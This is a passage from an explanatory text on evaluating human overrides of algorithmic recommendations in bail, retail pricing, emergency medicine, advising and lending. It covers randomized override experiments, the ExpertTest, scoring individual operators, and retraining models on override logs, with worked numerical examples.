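Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm would do better than 90% of the bail judges they studied, while the Dane County analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues favours the judges. The studies differ in their tools, locations and comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher.

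An invented example shows how both results could hold in a single court. Of 100 defendants, 10 would offend if released:

| Who decides | Detained | Detained unnecessarily | Released and offend | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 35 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Tool, at the judge's release rate | 20 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The tool ranks defendants better than the judge does, but it makes more errors because its cut-off is too strict for a court that gives both kinds of error equal weight. Angelova and colleagues' method would favour the tool, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' would favour the judge.

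In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and judges set it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent offence. Automatically applying recommendations for cash bail this often would impose it on many people who would not commit such an offence, however well the tool ranked defendants by risk. The trial therefore gives Dane County a good reason not to apply the recommendations automatically, but it doesn't show that judges were better than the tool at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

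Judges in Dane County rejected 11% of signature-bond recommendations and 48% of cash-bail recommendations. These rates are close to those in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, so nobody could have predicted from them that one study's results would favour the judges and the other's would favour the algorithm.

### Taking away the power to override

Hiding the recommendation tests whether showing it helps. To test whether overrides help, an organisation can let operators override in some cases and apply the recommendation automatically in others.

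*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchant's decision in the rest. Comparing stores that faced the same decision about the same product keeps the merchants' choice of products from distorting the result.

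Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that software has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know why customers are starting to buy it. The retailer could do better by allowing overrides only for growing products than by allowing or banning all of them.

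*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with a more precise design at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets each product's price in each country, and category managers can propose a larger discount. The company recorded these proposals as usual, then blocked them for a random group of products.

This design identifies the average of Y(D) − Y(R) over the cases in which D and R differ, which an ordinary paired record does not. In both groups, the company knew where managers wanted to override. It observed Y(D) where it applied the discount and Y(R) where it blocked the discount. It randomised clusters of similar products because a discount on one pair of boots can take sales from a similar pair.

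The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the managers did not know about it. To limit the risk, the company included only the half of proposed overrides that it expected to do worst, based on predicted profit margins. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because the managers' prices would have lost money on some of these products, which makes the baseline profit small.

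The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every kind of override. On products with a proposed discount, revenue fell by 38%, and profit showed no statistically significant change. That average combined good and bad overrides. Blocking the half with the better predicted margins reduced profit, so those overrides had been worth making. But 13 days is a short time in fashion, and a discount that looks costly now may reduce unsold stock at the end of the season.

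A lender could use the same design on the 70 applicants whom officers refused against the model's recommendation. If it lent to a random 35 of them and 9 defaulted, it would estimate that 18 of the 70 would default. Officers and the model make the same number of correct decisions if 17 would default, so an estimate of 18 slightly favors the officers. With 8 defaults instead of 9, the estimate would be 16 and would favor the model. The lender would need several thousand applications to tell clearly which makes more correct decisions. A bank may object less to this experiment than to most experimental lending, because its model recommended approving these applicants.

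Officers should not be able to tell which overrides the lender will block, and ideally knowing that some will be blocked should not change how they work. An officer who expects the lender to ignore half of her refusals may stop investigating doubtful applications, and the experiment would then underestimate how well she normally judges them.

### Smaller experiments

Some organisations can't block overrides but can still randomise a smaller set of decisions, such as near-ties. When an officer disagrees with the model but marks the case as close, the software picks one of the two decisions at random and logs the probability it used.

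Experimenting on close cases costs the lender little. With the earlier figures of 1 unit gained on a repaid loan and 4 lost on a default, a loan to an applicant with a 22% default risk loses 0.1 units on average. A hundred such loans would lose 10 units, whereas a hundred loans at a 40% risk would lose 100. But the results apply only to close cases. They can't show whether officers are right when they confidently refuse someone, and private information may matter most in those refusals.

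Another option is blind second review, in which the lender draws a random sample of past applications, removes the recommendation and the first officer's decision, and asks a second officer to decide. The sample should include acceptances as well as overrides, because a reviewer who knew that every case was an override could guess what the model had recommended. The reviewers in the medication studies were not blinded, since they knew that the doctor had overridden an alert and often saw the stated reason.

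Suppose the sample contains 50 applications that the model recommended approving but officers refused, and 50 that the model recommended approving and officers approved. If the second officers refuse 30 of the first group and 5 of the second, the files probably contain a warning sign that the model missed or underweighted. If they refuse 6 of the first group and 5 of the second, the original refusals probably came from something outside the file, such as a phone call, or from one officer's habits.

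At 12 minutes a case, this review would take 20 hours, and it would not affect any applicant. But it would show whether officers agree, not whether they are right, and two officers may agree because they share a prejudice.

### What a trial says about the next model

Companies may retrain a model several times before one trial finishes. An analyst can calculate a range for how well the new model would have done by itself on the old trial's cases. Predicting how people would decide with the new model's advice is harder, because nobody in the trial saw that advice.

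A more accurate algorithm does not always help people make better decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned different recommendation algorithms to participants in an online experiment, each of whom made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants did better with algorithms designed to complement their judgement than with one designed to make the best decisions by itself. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice mainly when they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than unaided participants and better than any of the algorithms alone.

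Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use an earlier trial to bound outcomes under a new model. Their main assumption is that, in any given case, the outcome after a correct prediction is at least as good as it would have been after a wrong one.

Take an invented trial in which doctors treated 1,000 patients with the help of an old diagnostic model, and 876 did well. The hospital later established every patient's true diagnosis, and it now runs a new model on the same records:

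| Predictions | Patients | Did well with the old model | Could do well with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 850 | 765 | 765 |
| New model right, old model wrong | 120 | 84 | 84 to 120 |
| New model wrong, old model right | 30 | 27 | 0 to 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 876 | 849 to 912 |

Without the assumption, the new model's total could be anywhere from 765 to 915. The assumption narrows this to between 849 and 912. That still doesn't prove the new model is better, because its 30 new mistakes might all be disastrous.

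The first row also depends on the assumption that doctors respond to the same prediction in the same way whichever model makes it. But doctors who learn that a model is more accurate may trust it more. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that greater trust leads to better outcomes when the prediction is right and worse ones when it is wrong. Suppose both models were right for 800 of the 850 patients and wrong for the other 50, and that 736 of the 800 and 29 of the 50 did well. If doctors trust the new model more, the total could be between 820 and 976. Data from further groups in the trial, such as patients treated without a model, might narrow this range.

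A correct prediction can do harm if people react badly to it. The loan officer who counted a missed payment twice refused an applicant after the model had correctly recommended approval. Zhang and colleagues suggest a check for trials that included two models. When one model was right and the other wrong, average outcomes should be no worse for people assigned to the model that was right. If they are worse, the assumption is false, but even if they aren't, it may still be false for some patients or for a future model.

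The method works best for diagnosis, where the hospital can eventually learn the right answer for every patient and the prediction does not change that answer. Selective labels make the method less suitable for lending. Zhang and colleagues describe an extension for some kinds of missing answers, but they have tested the method only in a simulation based partly on real data.

### Ethical and practical limits

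Some overrides prevent too much harm to be blocked at random. In the earlier hospital example, the doctor's 100 overrides prevented about 24.5 harms, so blocking half of them to measure that benefit would harm about 12 patients. Hiding the model's recommendation is easier to justify because the doctor still examines every patient and makes every decision. But that also becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the advice saves lives.

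Blinding can conflict with openness. A defendant may want to know whether a risk score influenced the judge, but telling only those whose judge saw a score could spoil the comparison. A court can instead tell everyone that a trial is under way without saying which group each case is in. This protects the comparison but gives defendants less information than they may want.

Trials also need cooperation from people who may not want their decisions evaluated. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Judging from Empirical Research* uses the bail trials to discuss whose support such research needs. In Dane County, the researchers had no power to order a court to randomise its hearings, and they designed the study with the county's Community Justice Council.

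Results can come too late to guide the decision that prompted the trial. Griffin and colleagues waited two years after the last randomised hearing to see what defendants did, and published their summary in January 2024. The county had already announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that it would provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020.

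## What can the records say about the operators' judgement?

A trial like Dane County's compares whole ways of making decisions. Managers also want to know whether their operators have useful knowledge that the model lacks, and which operators judge well. Even without an experiment, a log can sometimes show that operators as a group have such knowledge, but it reveals much less about individuals.

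### Knowing more and predicting better

Operators can know something the model doesn't and still be less accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulated example. The outcome Y is the sum of a recorded feature X, a private fact U and chance. X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and U between −1 and 1. The algorithm sees only X, so its best forecast of Y is X itself, and it uses that. The expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative. Her forecast adds 1 for each positive value and subtracts 1 for each negative one, with some random error.

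The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33. The expert's is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best possible rescaling. But her forecast contains information about U, which the algorithm doesn't receive. If an analyst subtracted the part of her forecast that comes from X and added a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's forecast, the error would fall from 1.33 to about 1.21.

Conversely, a loan officer may beat a badly built model simply because she makes better use of the same credit file. The bank might then get the same benefit from a better model.

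### The ExpertTest

Alur and colleagues' test, called ExpertTest, checks whether operators' judgements help to predict outcomes once the recorded features are taken into account. It starts from the hypothesis that they don't, so that among cases with the same X, the judgement and the outcome are unrelated. The steps are:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
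2. Count the operators' errors in the real data.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements but leave the outcomes where they are. Count the errors in this artificial dataset.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of artificial datasets with fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random. This share is roughly the probability that the operators would have done so well by chance if they had no useful private information.

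Suppose two patients have the same recorded features. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping her decisions would create two errors. If she had sent home the first and admitted the second, swapping would remove two errors. If she had admitted both, or if both patients had fared equally well, swapping would not change the number of errors.

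With yes-or-no decisions, a pair is informative only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. If doctors can't tell paired patients apart, they should be right about both patients in about half of these pairs. Swapping the two decisions either adds or removes both a needless admission and a wrongful discharge, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

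### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23, uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

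The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
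|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Both rules made more correct decisions than the doctors, but the doctors passed the ExpertTest easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs, 44 were informative, and 42 favoured the doctors. With a fair coin, a result that good would occur about once in 18 billion attempts. The paper gives the probability only as below 0.001 because it used 1,000 artificial datasets. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the probability was 0.061, which most researchers would not consider significant.

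Doctors may have learned things from talking to patients. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but are not part of the score.

### What passing the test leaves open

Passing the test doesn't show that doctors should have the final say, or how much their knowledge would improve decisions. It also doesn't show which doctors have the knowledge, since the analysis pools them all.

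The 42 pairs show that doctors used information beyond the score's nine inputs, but some of that information could already be in the hospital's computers. If the useful fact is a prescription for blood thinners, for example, the hospital could add the medication list to a model. To find out what only the doctors know, an analyst would have to match patients on everything a model could use, which makes close pairs much harder to find.

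Poor matches can produce false positives. If one patient in a pair has slightly worse blood results, the doctor can tell the two apart from the record alone. Alur and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 cases and an expert who had no private information. When they forced every case into a pair, the test wrongly indicated private information every time.

Failing the test is weak evidence that operators know nothing extra. In another simulation, the expert judged 70% of pairs correctly and every pair was informative. The test detected the expert's skill about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40. The bleeding study needed about 1,000 pairs to get 44 informative ones, so a small clinic using the test could easily miss real expertise.

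Selective labels are a more basic obstacle. Every informative pair for a lender would include a refused applicant, whose repayment the lender can't observe, so it can't run the test on its approvals and refusals. If officers also graded each applicant's risk, the lender could run the test on funded loans, but the result would describe only the applicants they approved.

The bleeding study has a milder form of this problem. A discharged patient who went to a hospital outside the system would count as having done well. Admission may also affect the outcome. Suppose two patients have identical bleeds that would stop without treatment. The one in hospital has a procedure, which counts as a bad outcome, while the one at home recovers. This pair would count as evidence of the doctor's judgement even if she had chosen at random which patient to admit. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist,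 not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that they could see readmissions. Both facts reduce the problem but don't rule it out, and they list decisions that affect outcomes as an important limitation of the test.

Seeing the recommendation first also weakens the test, because two cases with identical features get the same recommendation, and an officer who defers to the model will treat both alike. If this cuts the number of informative pairs from 40 to 5, the test will probably miss whatever the officer knows. If the model uses a feature that the log leaves out, an officer who merely copies the model will seem to have private information that actually came from the model. Recording the officer's judgement before she sees the recommendation avoids both problems.

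### When the decision is meant to change the outcome

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the ExpertTest to academic advising at Georgia State University. The university had run a randomised trial of an advising programme in which software flagged students at risk. Students in the programme earned better grades and were more likely to graduate, but the trial couldn't show whether this was due to the advisers' judgement.

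An adviser tries to change a student's outcome, so predicting that outcome correctly isn't enough. Schechtman and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of a fact that wasn't available to the algorithm, and if that fact makes the action more helpful. For example, an adviser arranged classes in nearby buildings after learning that a student's health condition made walking difficult.

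They prove that records of features, actions and outcomes can't establish all this without further assumptions, because confounding can produce the same records as a helpful action. A significant test result guarantees only that the action changed some students' outcomes (possibly for the worse), that advisers used information outside the recorded features, or both.

As with the hospital's overrides, helpful actions can go with bad outcomes because they go to people in trouble, so the adapted test looks for a link in either direction. The analysis covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 types of action. After correcting for the number of tests, Schechtman and colleagues found significant results for five:

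| Adviser's action | Students who received it were |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | More likely to have high grades that term |
| Asking the student to book an appointment | Less likely to have high grades |
| Correcting the student's schedule | Less likely to have high grades |
| Warning about academic progress | Less likely to have high grades |
| Recommending a schedule | More likely to enrol the next term |

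These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly expertly targeted. This is best read as an upper limit, because it counts every action of these types even if advisers targeted only some of them. The researchers also lacked the software's risk scores and matched students on facts from when they enrolled, such as high school grades. A warning that an adviser gave after seeing a student's marks from last term could therefore count as expertly targeted, even though software could have used the same marks.

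According to their written comments, advisers often asked students to book an appointment because those students had missed earlier ones, so the request itself is unlikely to have caused the lower grades. The link between recommending a schedule and enrolling also seems less likely to be causal, because students who ask for next term's schedule usually already plan to return.

### One operator's record

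Scoring individuals is harder because each operator has far fewer records. A demand planner's overrides can all be scored by whether they brought the forecast closer to actual demand. If she has 40 scored overrides and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of her observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points.

About 4 in 100 equally skilled planners would reach 65% (26 successes out of 40) by luck, and as many would fall to 35%. In a company with 50 such planners, there is an 87% chance that at least one would reach 65% and seem more skilled than the others.

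Even this calculation is correct only if each override succeeds or fails independently, and one heatwave can make a planner right about every soft drink she forecasts. If her 40 overrides fall into 8 groups of 5 that succeed or fail together, the standard error is 17.7 points.

A standard remedy is to shrink each planner's rate towards the group average:

estimate = group average + w × (own rate − group average),

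where w is the variance of true success rates between planners, divided by that variance plus the variance due to chance. To estimate the first variance, the company can take the variance of the observed rates and subtract the part due to chance. If true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50%, a planner who scores 65% gets these estimates:

| Scored overrides | Weight on her own record (w) | Estimated true rate |
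|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.29 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 57.5% |
| 400 | 0.80 | 62.0% |

At 40 overrides a year, she would need ten years to reach the last row.

The same arithmetic makes remedial training look better than it is. A planner who scores 35% on 40 overrides has an estimated true rate of 45.7%, so her score should rise by about 11 points the next year without any training. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a study of radiologists by measuring their ability on different patients' cases from those used to measure their improvement with AI. If the cases were the same, one unusually poor assessment would both lower a radiologist's measured ability and inflate the measured improvement. A company can likewise use one set of overrides to choose whom to train and a different set to judge the training.

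Shrinking deals with chance but not with differences in caseload. Suppose every planner's overrides succeed 70% of the time for established products and 45% for new ones. A planner with 30 overrides on established products and 10 on new ones would average 64%. A colleague with the opposite mix would average 51%. The company should compare each planner's score with the score expected for her mix of products, although this adjusts only for differences the company records.

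A bank's scores are also one-sided because it can't score an officer's refusals. They leave out any skill she has at spotting bad borrowers among the applicants the model would approve.

### Skill or preference?

Two operators' results may differ because one ranks cases better (skill) or because they use different cut-offs (preference). Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) say in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that standard ways of comparing doctors, judges and other decision-makers attribute all such differences to preferences.

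Suppose three doctors each see 100 similar patients, of whom 20 are ill:

| Doctor | Ill patients treated (of 20) | Healthy patients treated (of 80) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 14 | 82 |
| B | 19 | 36 | 63 |
| C | 16 | 39 | 57 |

Leaving chance aside, C is less skilled than A, since C treats 25 more healthy patients without catching any more ill ones. B catches three more ill patients than A but treats 22 more healthy ones. B's policy is better than A's if missing an ill patient is more than 7.3 times as bad as treating a healthy one.

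B may be just as skilled as A. In a common statistical model, each doctor forms a noisy impression of how ill a patient is and treats the patient if that impression is above a cut-off. If the noise is bell-shaped, A and B tell ill and healthy patients apart equally well, but B uses a lower cut-off. A score based on correct decisions nevertheless puts B close to C and far behind A.

Skill is easiest to separate from preference when the truth emerges whatever the decision. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) studies doctors who order a test and decide whether to prescribe before the result arrives. The result shows who was ill, so the researchers can calculate each doctor's rates of both kinds of error. In their model, each level of skill gives a curve of possible error rates, and a doctor's preference determines her position on that curve. The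 separation still depends on the model's curves having the right shape.

When some outcomes are hidden, Chan and colleagues rely on near-random assignment of cases, and conclude that skill and preference "may be partially identified". For example, the lenient loan officer described earlier had 12 defaults among 80 loans, and the strict officer had 6 among 60. They may rank applicants identically and differ only in their cut-offs. But if 14 of the strict officer's 60 loans had defaulted, a stricter cut-off couldn't explain the result, because removing loans from the lenient officer's 80 can't raise the number of defaults above 12. Unless the difference were due to chance, the strict officer would have to be worse at ranking applicants by risk.

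Skill and preference can also affect each other. A doctor who knows that she often misses an illness may treat more people to be safe. Her low cut-off would then be a sensible response to limited skill, and telling her to treat fewer people could do harm.

### Duties the score leaves out

A sound override can look wrong if the outcome measure covers only part of the operator's job. In the bleeding study, a doctor who suspected a heart attack might admit a patient with minor bleeding. The study would count the admission as a mistake if the patient needed no procedure for the bleeding, even if the doctor was right about the heart attack. Its outcome measure also excluded discharged patients who returned for reasons other than bleeding.

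The advising study had a similar problem with students who left the university. Some had transferred to a college that suited them better, and an adviser who helped them transfer would have served them well but lowered the university's retention rate.

More data would not fix this kind of error. Suppose a doctor admits 100 patients against a score's advice, of whom 30 need treatment for bleeding and another 25 need hospital care for something else. Her success rate is 55%, but a measure that counts only treatment for bleeding would put it at 30%. Thousands of cases would only make the hospital more certain of the wrong figure. Before rating operators' judgement, the hospital should ask them what they are trying to achieve and check whether the outcome measure includes it.

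### Using scores in appraisal

Once pay or promotion depends on a score, operators have a reason to change their decisions. Suppose an officer makes ten overrides that each have an 80% chance of being right and ten that each have a 60% chance. Her expected score, the share of her overrides that are right, is 70%. If she stops making the second ten, it rises to 80%, but the bank loses, on average, six good corrections to avoid four bad ones.

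*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies an extreme version of this problem mathematically. A decision-maker and a rival adviser each want only to be judged the better informed, and observers see only the outcome of the option chosen. If both choose at the same time, some scoring rule can identify the better-informed one in the long run. But with two options, no such rule can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, the same share that choosing at random would achieve.

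When one party sees the other's choice first, no scoring rule works in general. Babichenko finds an exception for choices between a safe option and a risky one, provided the adviser goes first. Lending resembles this exception, because refusing a loan is the safe option and the model makes its recommendation before the officer decides. Loan officers care about more than their score, and a model doesn't usually compete for the officer's job, so the results point to a possible problem with incentives but don't estimate what a bank would lose.

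A manager can still use individual scores to choose whose cases to review more closely. A planner with a 35% success rate on 40 overrides may have a problem worth finding, or may have had bad luck with new products. The manager would learn more from reading ten of her overrides with her than from her rank in the team. If a doctor admits more patients than her colleagues but ranks them just as well, the hospital should decide how cautious it wants all its doctors to be before marking her down for poor judgement.

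An organisation can compare its operators more fairly by giving them all the same past cases with known outcomes. This removes differences in caseload. Using 200 cases would cut the standard error to about 3.5 points. But the operators would be working from files, so the comparison would not measure any skill that depends on meeting the applicant or patient.

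## Can the model be retrained on overrides?

An organisation that decides not to score its operators may still want to use their decisions to improve its model. It has already paid for thousands of expert judgements, and retraining costs little by comparison.

When an officer refuses an applicant the model recommended approving, the lender could treat her decision as the correct answer and train the model to refuse similar applicants. It could instead treat the override as a preference, meaning only that this officer thought refusal was better than approval, and give it more weight if she is experienced. Or it could train on outcomes alone, in which case the refused applicant contributes no training data.

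### Final decisions as labels

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Operators correct 40 of these errors and wrongly override 18 of the 900 sound recommendations:

| Recommendation | Operator | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 882 | Right |
| Right | Overrides | 18 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Overrides | 40 | Right |
| Wrong | Accepts | 60 | Wrong |

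The final decisions are right in 922 cases, so the operators improved on the model's 900. But the model matches the final decisions in 942 cases. An analyst who treats those decisions as correct labels will report that the model is 94.2% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%. Of the 78 wrong labels, 60 are model errors that the operators accepted.

These labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model fixes 50 of the 60 errors that operators accepted and otherwise makes the same recommendations as the old one. Its true accuracy is 95%. But it disagrees with the labels in those 50 cases as well as in the original 58, so its measured accuracy is only 89.2%.

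Deference inflates the measured accuracy further. If the operators had deferred more and corrected only 10 of the model's errors, the model would have matched 97.2% of the final decisions without being any more accurate.

Retraining on final decisions can still help. If the recorded features were enough to reproduce every decision, the retrained model would be right in 922 cases instead of 900. Operators who judged as before would then accept every recommendation. The override rate would fall to zero and the measured accuracy would rise to 100%, but 78 errors would remain, and nobody could find them from the log.

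Training only on the 58 overrides doesn't solve the problem. In every override, the label is the opposite of the recommendation, so the model would get no examples of when a recommendation should stand.

Retraining can also fail when officers base overrides on private information. Suppose officers phone every applicant in some category and refuse 60% of them because of what they hear. The log doesn't include the calls, so the model can't tell these applicants apart. A model trained on the decisions would recommend refusing everyone in the category, including the 40% whom officers had good reason to approve. The lender would do better to record what officers learn from the calls and give the model that information.

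### Overrides as preferences

Singh and colleagues, who sorted clinicians' overrides into five types, propose learning from them much as developers train language models on people's preferences. When there are only two options, a preference is equivalent to a label, since rejecting one option means choosing the other. With more options, a preference is a weaker claim than a label. A clinician who refers a patient to a cardiologist instead of starting a recommended drug preferred the referral to the drug, but may not have thought it the best possible action. If she only changes the dose, the record also shows whether she thought the recommended dose was too high or too low.

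The proposal uses the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of working out scores from choices between pairs. Let q(a) be the quality of action a for a particular patient, and let r be the recommended action. Then

P(clinician chooses a over r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [q(a) − q(r)])).

If the two actions are equally good, the probability is 50%. The larger β is, the more reliably the clinician chooses the better action. Singh and colleagues make β depend on the clinician's capability κ, a number from 0 to 1 for each area of medicine:

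β = β₀ + β₁κ.

For example, let β₀ be 0.5 and β₁ be 3. A clinician with capability 0.2 has a β of 1.1, and one with capability 0.9 has a β of 3.2. If the recommended action is 1 unit better than the alternative, the less capable clinician overrides it 25% of the time and the more capable one 4% of the time.

Training fits q to make the logged choices as probable as possible, with each record weighted by β. Because β also appears in the formula for those probabilities, a record's influence is roughly proportional to β² when the two actions are close in quality.

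The weights are meant to prevent what the paper calls suppression bias, in which a system stops making sound recommendations because many clinicians find them hard to carry out. In the earlier heart failure example, if every clinician counts equally, the 35 who overrode the drug recommendation outnumber the 15 who accepted it, and the retrained model recommends referral instead. With the weights, if the 35 have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 have 0.9, the overrides have a combined influence of about 35 × 1.1² = 42 and the acceptances about 15 × 3.2² = 154, so the model keeps recommending the drug.

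Singh and colleagues also let the quality of an action depend on how the clinic earns money. Where insurers pay for each service, a referral brings in billable visits, so an override may reflect the clinic's finances as much as the patient's needs. A model trained on such overrides could learn to recommend the actions that earn the clinic the most.

### Capability or quality?

The calculation above assumed the clinicians' capability was known, but the proposed system has to estimate it from the same log. It first holds the quality scores fixed and rates each clinician by how well those scores predict the clinician's decisions. It then holds those ratings fixed, recalculates the quality scores, and repeats both steps.

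This procedure can settle on opposite answers depending on the ranking it starts with. If it starts with the drug ranked above referral, the 15 clinicians who accepted the recommendation look capable, their decisions get more weight, and the drug stays ranked first. If it starts with referral ranked above the drug, the 35 who overrode look capable, and referral stays ranked first.

The formula even favours the second answer, because it never gives a clinician more than a 50% chance of choosing the worse action, however low her capability. It can represent a novice who guesses but not one who consistently avoids a difficult treatment. With the numbers above, if the drug is better by 1 unit, each of the 35 overrides had a probability of 25% and each of the 15 acceptances 96%. If referral is better by 1 unit, those probabilities swap. Since there are more overrides than acceptances, the formula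 fits the log better if referral is the right choice.

Singh and colleagues say that the two quantities can be separated only if clinicians differ in capability. That condition is not enough on its own, because capability varies under both explanations. They acknowledge that without outside evidence the estimates could reach "any internally consistent fixed point", including one that reflects a bias the clinicians share.

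One proposed remedy is to set the initial capability ratings from credentials, experience and specialty. This assumes that senior clinicians are more likely to be right when they disagree with junior ones, which may be reasonable for this drug, but nobody can confirm it from the log. The other is to check the trained model against patients' outcomes, but this comparison is confounded because clinicians choose which patients to treat differently from the recommendation.

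Collecting more of the same records won't help. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians could generate 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, but all of these could be consistent with both explanations. A few cases with known answers would be more useful. If all 50 clinicians worked through the same past heart failure cases, for which a specialist panel had already established the right treatment, the hospital could rate the clinicians' capability without using the disputed recommendations.

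### Using expert decisions only where experts agree

Another approach is to use experts' decisions as labels only for cases that nearly all of them decide the same way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) developed this approach for a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county wanted to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years of a call. It could observe this outcome only for calls that staff had chosen to investigate, so a model trained on those outcomes had no data on the kinds of calls that staff never investigate.

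The researchers filled this gap by assuming that no placement was needed for calls whose recorded features gave them less than a 5% chance of investigation. This did not change overall performance on the real data, because few calls had so low a chance. It helped in a partly simulated test, but there the researchers had set the outcome to "no placement" for every call with a 90% or lower chance of investigation, which guaranteed that the staff's refusals were correct.

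*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to outcomes that are observed but too narrow. For example, a child may be at serious risk even if support for the family makes a placement unnecessary. A label based on placement would count the call about that child as low risk, although the staff were right to investigate.

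Their method, label amalgamation, starts by training a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features. It picks out cases where the model predicts one decision with at least 95% probability. It then checks whether the prediction depends on only one or two experts, by calculating how much it would change if each expert's past cases counted slightly more. This matters if, say, one person handles most night-time calls and always treats them the same way. Cases that pass both checks take the expert's decision as their label, and all others keep the observed outcome.

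The 95% threshold excludes most decisions that depended on private information, because the recorded features alone could not predict them that well. A model can therefore learn from this method how experts use the recorded facts, but not what else they know.

The new labels are better only if the experts' decisions are correct more often than the observed outcomes reflect the real goal. Suppose the experts decide 200 of 1,000 cases consistently, and the observed outcome reflects the real goal in 150 of those 200. If the experts' decisions are correct in 180, amalgamation reduces the number of wrong labels by 30. If they are correct in only 120, it increases the number by 30. An analyst can't tell from the log which is true, because the log doesn't contain the real goal.

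De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with vital signs from real emergency patients and 20 simulated triage experts. The observed outcome was admission to hospital, but some patients who were elderly or in severe pain also needed priority care without being admitted. The table gives each model's AUC for identifying patients who truly needed priority:

| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on all expert decisions | Trained on amalgamated labels |
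|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for most patients, guess for the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them deny priority to every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All wrongly deny priority to 80% of women who need it | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All deny priority to every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method performed well even when copying every expert decision would have produced a poor model. It failed when all the experts shared an absolute prejudice, because their decisions about women were then perfectly consistent.

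A large change in how often the model selects each group is one warning sign that the experts are biased. In the last scenario, amalgamation shifted the gap in selection rates between women and men by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased scenarios. But a shift doesn't prove bias, because better labels should also change the selection rates if the original outcome understated one group's needs.

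Both models were tested on 46,544 real hotline calls, one amalgamated and the other trained on placements alone. Among the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest, the amalgamated model's picks included more that had confirmed maltreatment or led to services for the family. It predicted placement about as well as the other model. The test doesn't measure how the model would do on calls that staff didn't investigate. The outcomes also depended on social workers, who decided which reports to confirm and which families to help, and who may share some of the hotline staff's beliefs.

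These calls date from 2010 to 2014, before the county used a risk model, so the staff decided without one. In a log of decisions made with a model in use, decisions may be consistent because people defer to the model. If loan officers accept 97% of the refusals the model recommends for low-scoring applicants because they trust the score, amalgamation would label all those applicants as bad borrowers, even though the officers' apparent agreement would mostly repeat the model's own recommendations.

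### Takeovers in robotics and driving

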